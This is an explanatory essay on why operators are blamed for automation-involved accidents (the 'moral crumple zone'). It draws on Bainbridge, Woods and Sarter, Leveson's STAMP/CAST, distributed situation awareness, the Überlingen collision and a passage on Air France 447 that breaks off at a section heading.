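# Automation accidents as system failures, and why operators are still blamed: the moral crumple zone

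## Automation accidents and the questions asked after them

An automation-involved accident is one in which a machine's control of a task, or its handing back control, contributed to the harm. Such accidents have happened on ships and in aircraft, cars and chemical plants. The operator is the person working directly with the system when it fails, such as a pilot, a safety driver in a test car or a control-room worker. Investigators often trace these accidents to design, training and management as well as to anything the operator did, but the operator still tends to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the moral crumple zone.

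In a hypothetical accident, a ferry with two engines is crossing a harbour on autopilot. The starboard engine begins to lose power, which pulls the bow to starboard. The autopilot compensates with more and more port rudder, so the heading on the display stays steady for eleven minutes. Then the rudder reaches its limit, an alarm sounds and the autopilot disconnects. The ferry swings to starboard, and the officer on watch has about ten seconds to keep it from hitting a breakwater. He mistakes the swing for a steering fault and switches to the backup steering, but reducing power on the port engine would have straightened the ship. The ferry hits the breakwater and a passenger dies.

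### Four questions about one accident

The question of what caused the harm has several answers: the failing engine, an autopilot design that hid the failure, the officer's choice of switch, and perhaps a training course that never covered the case. Woods and Sarter (1998) argue in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a study of airline crews and their automated systems, that failures always have several contributors, each necessary but none sufficient alone.

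One question is who erred, that is, who did something other than what they meant to do or what the task called for. The officer erred, and arguably so did the engineers who let the autopilot use all the available rudder before any alarm sounded. People often err without deserving blame, so finding that someone erred doesn't settle whether they are to blame.

On most accounts, a person is morally to blame only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or ought to have known, what was at stake. The case against the officer is weaker because he had only ten seconds to act and his display was reassuring. It would be much stronger if he had been drunk on watch.

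Who is legally liable depends on local law. A ferry company may have to pay for its officer's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong, but a criminal court will usually require proof of something worse than a mistake.

A headline such as "Officer's error caused ferry death" presents one mistake as if it were the only cause, and many readers will infer guilt from it.

### What air accident investigators are there to decide

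International aviation rules separate these questions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets standards for accident investigation in an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), now in its thirteenth edition, the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the standard: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." The annex dates from 1951, but the rule came later. The amendment history in the annex's foreword lists the objective of an investigation among the changes of 1975, and the separation of investigations from blame proceedings among those of 1994. In March 2026 ICAO adopted further changes on conflicts of interest and access to evidence, which apply from November 2028 and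 keep prevention as the only purpose.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) carries the same idea into the definition of a cause. Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and identifying them "does not imply the assignment of fault" or of liability. (In that law "operator" means the airline or other body that flies the aircraft. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the word for the person at the controls.)

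The separation is practical. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching slides, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, leave blame to the courts on the ground that blame prevents people from understanding what happened and how to fix it. To stop the next ferry from hitting the breakwater, an investigator needs to know why the backup switch looked like the right choice.

Courts still ask about fault and liability, and they often need the investigators' facts to decide. In the United States, the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, part of the online code of federal regulations, bars the use in suits for damages of National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that state an accident's probable cause, but it does not bar the factual reports of the board's investigators. AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation* says that lawsuits have sometimes ended in a different finding of fault from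 the one the board's probable cause suggested, though AOPA represents pilots and so has a stake in the point. Prosecution is a separate concern, and Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Applauds ICAO Amendment to Annex 13* (2006) welcomed new provisions against using safety information in legal proceedings against operational staff, a protection the foundation had campaigned for since 2003.

Investigations are also slow. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention?* gives a deadline of 30 days for a preliminary report and, if possible, 12 months for a final one. Many investigations miss these deadlines. IFALPA's *Infographic*, from the international pilots' federation, cites an airline industry review in which only 63% of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023 had completed reports. Newspapers cover accidents sooner, so the public may have settled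 on a culprit before investigators publish a cause.

### The sharp end, the blunt end and hindsight

Safety researchers call the people in direct contact with a hazard the sharp end of a system. The blunt end consists of the designers, managers and regulators who shape the conditions those people work in. On the ferry, the officer is at the sharp end, and the firm that designed the autopilot and the company that bought it are at the blunt end.

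The 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky, shows how different the pilots' actions and the conditions around them can look, although it was not an automation accident. The pilots took off from runway 26, which was too short for their aircraft, instead of runway 22. They had not checked the compass against the runway heading, and they had broken the rule against idle conversation at critical moments. MIT OpenCourseWare, drawing on an analysis by the Comair pilot Paul Nelson, also describes the conditions they were working in. Construction work had changed the taxi route, and the crew's chart did not show the change. The airport had faxed Comair a notice, but Comair's internal processes left it out of the crew's flight papers. One controller, short of sleep, was doing the work of two positions.

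According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, when systems fail, the people with a stake in them tend to blame unreliable individuals at the sharp end, where the system is operated. The search for causes usually ends once it has found such a person, before it reaches the rest of the system. Statistics can encourage this. Woods and Sarter put the share of aviation mishaps to which human performance contributed at 70 to 75%. They object to reading that figure as a "human error problem" to be solved by removing or retraining the human, since many other factors may have contributed to the same mishaps.

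Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, makes the early stop feel justified. After the ferry crash, anyone can point out that a gauge on the bridge showed the starboard engine losing power the whole time, but the officer had no reason to single out that gauge from the others on the panel. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, had already observed that such events look baffling to outsiders who know the true state of affairs. Woods and Sarter use this reaction as a rough test. If reviewers say that all the necessary data was available and ask why nobody put it together, a minor event probably grew worse through a series of small misjudgements by people and machines.

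Hindsight can also lead people to judge designers and managers unfairly. A flaw in an autopilot is easy to see after it has killed someone. Woods and Sarter warn that nobody learns much by replacing "pilot error" with "designer error".

### Distributed cognition

How much of a system an inquiry should examine also depends on what one counts as the part that thinks. Distributed cognition is the view that people and devices can together remember, notice and decide, so the group is the unit to study. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins developed it in the 1990s from work on ship navigation teams and airline cockpits. In one of his examples, a crew preparing to land looks up the speeds for the aircraft's weight on a printed card, then sets movable markers at those speeds on the airspeed dial. Neither pilot has to remember the speeds during the approach, because they can compare the needle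 with the markers at a glance. A researcher who studied only the pilots' memory would miss the speeds stored on the card and the dial. The choice of unit also determines which failures investigators see. If a marker is in the wrong place, investigators who study the whole cockpit will ask how the card, the dial and the second pilot's check all failed to prevent the mistake, instead of only recording a lapse by whoever set the marker.

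### What automation leaves for people to do

The paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is still the standard account of how automation changes the operator's job. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. A designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and the designer has often given little thought to whether a person can do them. Those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

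Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades with disuse. An experienced plant operator who changes a setting makes few movements, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a computer do the work may have become a beginner again. When the output starts to swing, that operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Knowledge of the process also fades, since people build it up by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have.

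The operator also needs a sense of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. An operator who has to act at once after a long period of automatic control has minimal information to work with.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge relied on laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Alarms can alert operators, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that designers install a computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person, then ask a person to check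 its decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates a related point from Bainbridge's paper, that a monitor must be skilled to know what to look for and to be useful in a takeover.

Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and some of the results it reports favour automation. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a busy cockpit simulator performance was better with an autopilot. The difficulty lies in the rare moments when the automation can no longer control the process. The most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training, which Bainbridge calls perhaps the final irony.

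### Automation surprises

*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes another problem, this one in airliners. An automation surprise occurs when the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. Woods and Sarter report that pilots at such moments ask questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

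A mode is a setting that changes what the system does with the same input. Suppose a dial sets the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another. A pilot who enters 33 and believes the first mode is active expects a gentle descent of 3.3 degrees. If the second is active, the aircraft descends at 3,300 feet a minute. Woods and Sarter call this a mode error and classify it as a breakdown between person and machine, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds to the same input in two ways. Some systems also change mode without a direct command, in response to sensor readings or internal logic.

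In Woods and Sarter's account, surprise is most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the system works, and the displays give weak feedback about what the system is doing and will do next. Crews usually discover the misunderstanding when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then, they may have little time to recover. Training does not fully close the gaps in understanding. Instructors told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service.

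The evidence for this comes from simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and accident investigations. It is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any estimate of how often the mechanism causes deaths. In ordinary flying, these breakdowns happened occasionally and usually had no consequences. Woods and Sarter thought this was largely because pilots were good at working around awkward equipment.

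Researchers also disagree about where to look for the remedy. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) distinguishes two approaches. One measures the individual's thinking against a norm, while the other studies how people make sense of events within a distributed system. A field study, *Models of automation surprise*, compared the two and found that its data fitted the second well.

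### The handoff

A handoff occurs when automation returns control to a human, often without warning and in an abnormal situation. The human may be out of practice, only partly aware of what is happening, and confused about which mode the automation is in, all at the same time. The best-known case is the autopilot disconnection on Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

The events that led to the ferry's handoff began eleven minutes before it. Bainbridge had pointed out that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for its effects, so no trend appears until the process is beyond control. Woods and Sarter describe the same sequence in aircraft, where ice or engine trouble makes the lift uneven and the autopilot silently compensates until it nears its limit. They call the result a bumpy transfer of control. A human pilot holding the aircraft level against a growing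 pull would probably mention it to the other pilot, or the other would see the effort.

Earlier warnings are the obvious fix, but they are hard to design well. Woods and Sarter found that simple threshold alarms often come too early or too late, and that a signal for every automatic correction would soon be a nuisance. They wanted displays that show when the automation is having difficulty or approaching the limit of its authority.

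How much a warning helps depends on the time available. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes, Bainbridge thought, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For somewhat faster failures, operators can buy time with responses practised repeatedly in a realistic simulator. When a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argued, they should not build the process.

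## What it means to locate an error in a system

A coordination failure is a failure in what passes between the parts of a system, such as a command, a warning or a measurement. It can occur even when each part works as designed. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes a case from a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of the water that cooled it. Its programmers had been told to make it leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if anything in the plant went wrong. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the computer did as specified. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through the relief valve.

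The plant lacked a rule that the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve. No part had broken, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. Calling it a coordination failure helps engineers see what to fix, but it doesn't mean that nobody made a mistake, since somebody wrote an incomplete specification.

### The collision over Überlingen

The mid-air collision near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, is a harder case because several kinds of failure contributed to it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard, many of them schoolchildren, was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and a single controller in Zurich was responsible for them. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a device that tracks nearby aircraft and orders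 the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When both aircraft have it, the devices coordinate so that one crew is ordered to climb and the other to descend.

Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders and radio recordings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Fifty seconds before impact, TCAS announced traffic in both aircraft. Seven seconds later the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly. As its crew began to descend, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out the order to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller repeated his instruction and the crew acknowledged it. The Boeing's captain obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided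 at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The BFU's findings include examples of three kinds of failure that people tend to confuse. A broken component doesn't do what it was designed to do. That night, the backup telephone system in Zurich had a technical fault. An individual slip happens when a person fails to do something they meant to do. The controller meant to keep the aircraft apart, but for five minutes he paid more attention to a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen and noticed the conflict too late. A bad management decision affects working conditions before anyone makes a slip. Managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, had for years let one of the two night controllers rest when traffic was light, which left the other to run two workstations on two radio frequencies.

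The opposite orders were a coordination failure. BFU found no evidence of a TCAS malfunction, and the controller's instruction, though late, was workable. If the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. The aircraft would probably also have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller could not have known that he was contradicting the device, because TCAS did not transmit its orders to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio after 23 seconds, but the two pilots spoke over each other while the Airbus crew was also calling, and the controller did not take in the message. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, although TCAS only works as intended if pilots put it first. BFU described the international rules as incomplete and partly contradictory.

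Each of these failures helps explain the accident. A controller who had noticed the conflict two minutes earlier would have prevented it, but another crew could still have received contradictory orders from a controller and TCAS. BFU therefore listed both immediate and systemic causes. The two immediate causes were the late instruction and the crew's descent against the TCAS order. Of the three systemic causes, two concerned Skyguide's management and one concerned the poor integration of TCAS into aviation.

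The BFU stated that its purpose was not to assign blame, but the press assigned it anyway, and not always to the same parties. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reported that human error was the primary cause. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* described Skyguide as the most widely criticised party.

In February 2004, three months before BFU published the report, Vitaly Kaloyev, whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev, stabbed the controller, Peter Nielsen, to death at Nielsen's home. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent manslaughter and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine.

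### Event chains and Swiss cheese

The traditional explanation of an accident is a chain of events, each leading to the next. Leveson objects that the analyst must choose where the chain starts and what connects its links, and that the facts do not determine either choice. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. One of its pilots had asked for clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer. R was the computer's code for another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains.

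Nobody disputes those two events, but one analyst can connect them through the crew's haste and another through a chart that labelled Rozo with an R when the computer needed the full name. Others could point to the computer's display, the airline's training or the lack of an international standard for such databases. Leveson lists seven possible links, each of which fully explains the sequence, so an analyst who picks only one is also choosing whom or what to blame.

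In the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed around 1990, a system's defences are slices of cheese with holes. Some holes are active failures, such as slips and rule violations by the people directly operating the system. Others are latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which may go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice.

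The Swiss cheese model led investigators to look beyond the operator, and it fits much of what happened at Überlingen, where the staffing, the telephones and the controller's attention all had holes. It does not fit the last half-minute well. TCAS worked, and the controller's instruction was a second defence that could also have worked. The aircraft collided because the two defences interfered with each other, which the model does not represent.

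The image also suggests that an extra slice never makes things worse. Leveson gives a counterexample from a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software for safety. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the added system that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. In her later book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson grants that event chains and Swiss cheese are easy to grasp but argues that they oversimplify causes. Defenders of Reason's model reply that it already includes the wider organisation through latent conditions, and that a careful analyst need not treat it as a simple sequence.

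### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents are failures of control. Safety depends on constraints, which are limits on behaviour that must always hold, such as "water must be flowing before catalyst enters the reactor". A control structure, made up of layers of controllers from regulator to operator and software, enforces these constraints by giving commands and receiving feedback.

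Any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how the process works and what state it is in. A thermostat's model can be little more than the current and target temperatures. An air traffic controller's is much larger and can go wrong in more ways. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when the model and the process no longer match. Once the Zurich controller saw the Tupolev descending, he turned back to the Airbus, apparently believing that he had solved the problem. In his model the Tupolev was descending and the Boeing was level, but both were descending.

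STAMP treats coordination failures as a separate category. Leveson draws on Jacques Leplat's studies of steel industry accidents to identify two places where these failures tend to occur. In boundary areas, one controller's responsibility ends where another's begins, and each may leave a job to the other. At one steelworks, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because two departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. In overlap areas, two controllers act on the same thing and may give it conflicting commands. Leplat found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of shared activity, although these made up only a small part of the total. The Tupolev was in an overlap area for its last 36 seconds, with both a person and a device giving instructions about its altitude.

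CAST, or Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, is the method for analysing accidents with this model. BFU did not use it, but its findings can illustrate the steps:

1. Name the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it. Here the hazard was two aircraft too close together, and the constraint was the minimum separation, which was seven nautical miles that night.
2. Draw the control structure, with the commands going down and the feedback coming up. The drawing for Überlingen would have no line carrying TCAS orders to the controller.
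3. Examine the physical process for failures and unsafe interactions. Neither aircraft had a technical defect.
4. For each person or device in direct control, write down its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the flaws in its model of the process and the context. The Tupolev's commander continued to descend against a TCAS order, apparently in the belief that the controller's instruction came first. The context includes the wording of the manual and a lack of simulators in which the crew could practise with TCAS.
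5. Do the same for each higher level, adding controllers until the weaknesses lower down have an explanation. This brings in Skyguide's managers, the airlines and the bodies that wrote the TCAS rules.
6. Look across the whole structure for poor coordination and for changes that weakened it over time. The maintenance work in Zurich had put the radar into a reduced mode without the visual conflict alert, and nobody had assessed the risk.
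7. Recommend changes to the structure. BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller said, and to begin developing a way to send the device's orders to the ground.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare, analysts using CAST assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and try to work out why each action made sense at the time. They do the same for the organizations behind the operators. In the analysis of the Comair crash at Lexington, for example, the airport authority believed that complying with federal guidelines was enough for safety. This was understandable because the last three federal inspections had found complete compliance.

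Unlike a chain-of-events analysis, CAST does not end at a root cause. Leveson expects every level of the system to have contributed to an accident, and admits that STAMP will probably be of little use in lawsuits because it does not assign blame to a particular person or group. She also reports that the models she and her colleagues built of several accidents were more complete than the official accounts, but this was an informal evaluation by the method's developers.

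### Distributed situation awareness

Situation awareness is the human factors term for knowing what is going on around you well enough to act on it. Investigators often point to its loss. *A systemic perspective of situation awareness* (Masys, 2005) cites a study of major airlines that attributed 88% of accidents involving human error to problems with situation awareness. It then uses the Überlingen collision to argue that awareness in aviation is spread across people and machines.

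The human factors researchers Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker have developed a similar idea in detail, which they call distributed situation awareness. It is the information about a situation that is active across all the people and devices in a system at a given moment. It depends on transactions, which are exchanges between two agents that pass on information and change what the receiver does with it. An agent can be a person or a device, such as the speed card in Hutchins's cockpit.

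In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015) explain that with this approach, analysts don't have to guess what anyone was thinking. Analysts draw a network of the pieces of information in use and the relations between them, then work out who had access to what, and when. Unlike a chain of events, the network has no first event, and it shows exchanges between defences, which the Swiss cheese model leaves out. The three researchers have also applied the approach to the loss of Air France 447.

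A transaction can fail in four ways, and all four happened around Überlingen:

- Absent: the exchange never takes place. A controller in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning of the conflict two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone.
- Inappropriate: the wrong information passes. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev that the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on the left.
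- Incomplete: some of the necessary information is missing. The supervisor described the night's maintenance only in general terms, and the controller did not know that he had lost his visual conflict alert.
- Misunderstood: the receiver draws the wrong meaning from it. The Tupolev's crew heard the order to climb but did not infer that the other aircraft had probably received an order to descend.

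These categories can overlap. The message about two o'clock was wrong, and it may also have made the crew think there was a third aircraft, in which case they misunderstood it too.

### Does the system lose awareness, or a person?

Salmon and colleagues argue that systems, not individuals, lose situation awareness. This is a stronger claim than that information is spread around a system. Their main example is a 2007 collision at a railway level crossing near Kerang, Australia, in which a truck hit a passenger train and 11 people on the train died. Official investigators could not determine why the truck driver had not responded to the warning lights in time. Prosecutors charged him, and a jury acquitted him.

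Salmon and colleagues point out that the driver had used the crossing about once a week for seven years without meeting a train. Reports of earlier near misses had not been passed on through the system, a risk assessment tool had rated the crossing as not a major concern, tight budgets had delayed upgrades, and features of the site hid the train from view. They conclude that the system was at fault for the loss of awareness.

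The argument behind this conclusion has five steps:

1. Acting safely in a complex system takes information that no single person or device holds in full.
2. The information reaches those who need it only through transactions.
3. The awareness needed for safety therefore emerges from the interactions between the parts, and nobody can find it by studying one person's thinking.
4. Since no individual holds this awareness alone, no individual can lose it alone.
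5. So when awareness is lost, the system has lost it, and not the individual.

Überlingen supports the first two steps. The controller knew what he had told the Tupolev but not what TCAS had ordered. The Tupolev's crew knew both but not what the Boeing was doing. Another controller, in Karlsruhe, could see the conflict but could not reach anyone who could resolve it.

Mica Endsley, whose account of situation awareness is the most widely used, would object to the third step. For Endsley, awareness is something a person has, and it consists of perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A radar screen can hold data, but it does not understand anything. This view does not require blaming operators, because a badly designed display can deprive a careful person of awareness.

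The objection exposes a difficulty in saying that the system "lost" awareness. If a system is aware of any information active within it, the system at Überlingen was aware of the conflict for the last two minutes, because the alert had gone off in Karlsruhe. Salmon and colleagues come close to admitting this. They imagine a doctor testifying in court that he did not know a drug combination had once harmed the patient, and that the system may have been aware of it but no transaction brought him the information. In that case the system had the information and failed to deliver it, which also describes Überlingen better than a loss of awareness does.

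In a 2015 essay, *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker objected to the concept of "lost awareness" because he considered it a judgment made in hindsight. Investigators compare what a person knew with what turned out to matter, then present the difference as the cause. Salmon and colleagues, summarizing the essay, show that this reasoning can become circular when lost awareness is blamed on complacency and is also the evidence for that complacency.

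Salmon and colleagues agree with Dekker about individuals and think that attributing awareness to the system solves the problem. They argue that the system lost awareness, which they treat as an emergent property of such systems that does not reduce to individual thinking. This does not answer Dekker's complaint about hindsight. An analyst who knows that a truck hit a train can still pick out the missing transactions that would have prevented the collision and ignore the many others that were missing on ordinary days.

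The systems view has one advantage here because transactions leave records. BFU could show that the direct telephone lines to Zurich were out of use from 21:23 until shortly before the collision, and this would have been just as true if the aircraft had missed each other. If analysts also listed in advance the transactions that a night shift needs, any missing transaction would count as a gap whether or not anyone died.

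Even if awareness does belong to the system, the fourth step does not follow from the third. Four people can carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, but any one of them can drop it. If the call from Karlsruhe had got through and the Zurich controller had understood it but done nothing, the network would have delivered the information and the controller, one part of it, would have failed. Kerang is less clear, because the driver checked the lights but did not perceive them as flashing, which could be a failure of the lights or of the driver.

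Salmon and colleagues accept that individuals do lose awareness but say that it isn't useful to call this the cause of an accident. They advise investigators to start with the system and then focus inwards on individuals if necessary. This is sound advice about where to begin, and it still allows an investigation to conclude that one person failed, though whether that person deserves blame is a separate question.

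### Do different analysts reach the same results?

If an error lies in a system, competent analysts with the same facts should find it in roughly the same place. So far their agreement has been modest. In the most thorough test, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and colleagues (2023) trained 30 safety practitioners and researchers in CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet. AcciMap users place contributing factors on levels running from government down to equipment and draw lines between related ones. AcciNet is a newer method that starts from a network of tasks. The participants analysed the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber automated test car killed a pedestrian, and repeated the analysis four weeks later.

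The researchers compared the analyses in pairs. They counted the choices that appeared in both analyses (hits, H), only in the first (false alarms, FA), only in the second (misses, M) and in neither (correct rejections, CR). They then combined the counts into a single score:

score = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The researchers treated 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

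| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Agreement between analysts was clearly higher with CAST than with the other methods, but no method reached an acceptable level. This comparison used only ten of the 30 participants. Most of the 30 were new to the methods and had an hour for each analysis, so experienced teams might agree more. But the task was easier than a real investigation, because the researchers supplied the list of contributing factors and, for CAST, the finished control structure.

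The weakest results in AcciMap were for the connections analysts drew between factors. When one analyst connected two factors, another made the same connection only about a quarter of the time. When the 30 participants repeated the analysis, 26 had at best a low to moderate match with their own earlier connections. This is a serious problem for an approach that looks for errors in the relations between parts.

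Earlier studies had similar results. Hulme and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Igene, Johnson and Long in which three teams used AcciMap on a healthcare case and drew 15, 31 and 21 connections. The teams agreed more about factors close to the physical work than about organisational factors at the blunt end.

In *Testing the criterion-referenced concurrent validity of AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet* (2021), Hulme and colleagues compared practitioners' analyses with those of experts and found only a weak to moderate match for all three methods. In 2019, Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four published analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two analyses that used STAMP shared 65% of their causal factors and the two that used AcciMap shared 38%, but the overlap between the methods was only 8%.

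An accident has many contributors, so two analysts can list different factors and both be right. Their disagreement matters more when someone wants to identify the decisive factor or decide which manager to hold responsible. None of these four studies included an event-chain method, so they do not show that looking for the person at fault would produce more agreement.

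## Air France 447: how coordination broke down

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Less than four hours later it crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage, at a depth of 3,900 metres, and raise the flight recorders. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used the recordings to reconstruct the end of the flight almost second by second in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The report gives times in UTC, three hours ahead of Rio.

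### The probes and the handoff

At about 02:02 the captain, who was 58 and had nearly 11,000 flying hours, went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The flying pilot, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 hours. The monitoring pilot, on the left, was 37 and had 6,547. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, approaching a cluster of storm clouds near the equator. The flying pilot warned the cabin crew of turbulence, and at about 02:08 the copilots turned the aircraft 12 degrees left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar.

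An A330 measures its speed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that take in the oncoming air. Computers calculate the speed from the pressure inside each tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. The tubes have heaters, but at high altitude ice crystals can collect inside them faster than the heaters can melt them. The pressure in the tube then drops, and the indicated speed falls sharply even though the aircraft has not slowed down. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

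Three probes protect against the failure of one because the flight computers reject a speed that differs too much from the other two. On flight 447, ice affected all three within about four seconds, so the computers had no two reliable readings to use. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, soon followed by the automatic thrust control, and the flying pilot said, "I have the controls."

The computers also switched to a different control law, meaning a different set of rules for turning movements of the pilot's sidestick into movements of the surfaces on the wings and tail. Normal law, which applies when everything works, limits what the stick can make the aircraft do. For example, it limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, the lift drops and the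 aircraft stalls. (The term does not refer to the engines.) Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

In normal law, an A330 cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Flight 447 went into alternate law, which has a stall warning but no such protection. In BEA's account, the autopilot and the control law are separate, and normal law also applies when a pilot is flying by hand. The copilots therefore lost both the autopilot that had been flying the aircraft and the limit that would have kept them from stalling it. Elish (2019) describes normal law differently, as a state in which the autopilot's decisions override the pilot's.

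### From 35,000 feet to the sea

As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The flying pilot moved his stick left and back, which raised the nose. He overcorrected the roll, swinging the stick almost from one stop to the other, and within about ten seconds the nose had risen from 2.5 to 11 degrees above the horizon. The stall warning sounded twice, each time for less than a second. The speed on the left-hand display had fallen from about 275 knots to 60. At 02:10:16 the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and mentioned alternate law.

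The pilot who was not flying noticed that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, which slowed the climb but did not stop it. At about 02:10:36, with the aircraft at about 37,000 feet, the left-hand speed display recovered and correctly showed 223 knots. The aircraft had lost about 50 knots in the climb.

The stall warning began again at 02:10:51, at an angle of attack of about 6 degrees, and this time it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The flying pilot set full thrust and raised the nose. Judging by test flights Airbus made afterwards, the airframe was probably shaking hard enough a few seconds later to deter a pilot from raising the nose further. Responding to the stick, the control computers moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface at the tail, from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and it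 stayed there for the rest of the flight. At the top of the climb, about 38,000 feet, the angle of attack was 16 degrees. All three speed displays were working again by then and showed 185 knots.

At 02:11:37 the monitoring pilot said "controls to the left" and took over. The flying pilot took control back almost at once without saying so. The captain came into the cockpit five seconds after the monitoring pilot's call. During the next few seconds all the recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees.

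The aircraft never recovered. The flying pilot held the stick back and to the left for about 30 seconds, then pushed it forward, but no valid angle-of-attack reading was below 35 degrees. At 02:13:32 the aircraft was near 10,000 feet. About fifteen seconds later both copilots were moving their sticks at the same time, and the flying pilot told his colleague to take the controls. The ground proximity alarm sounded from 02:14:17, and the recordings end at 02:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The nose was still 16 degrees above the horizon, but the aircraft was descending about as fast as it was moving forward, so it was falling at roughly 45 degrees.

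### What the cockpit showed the crew

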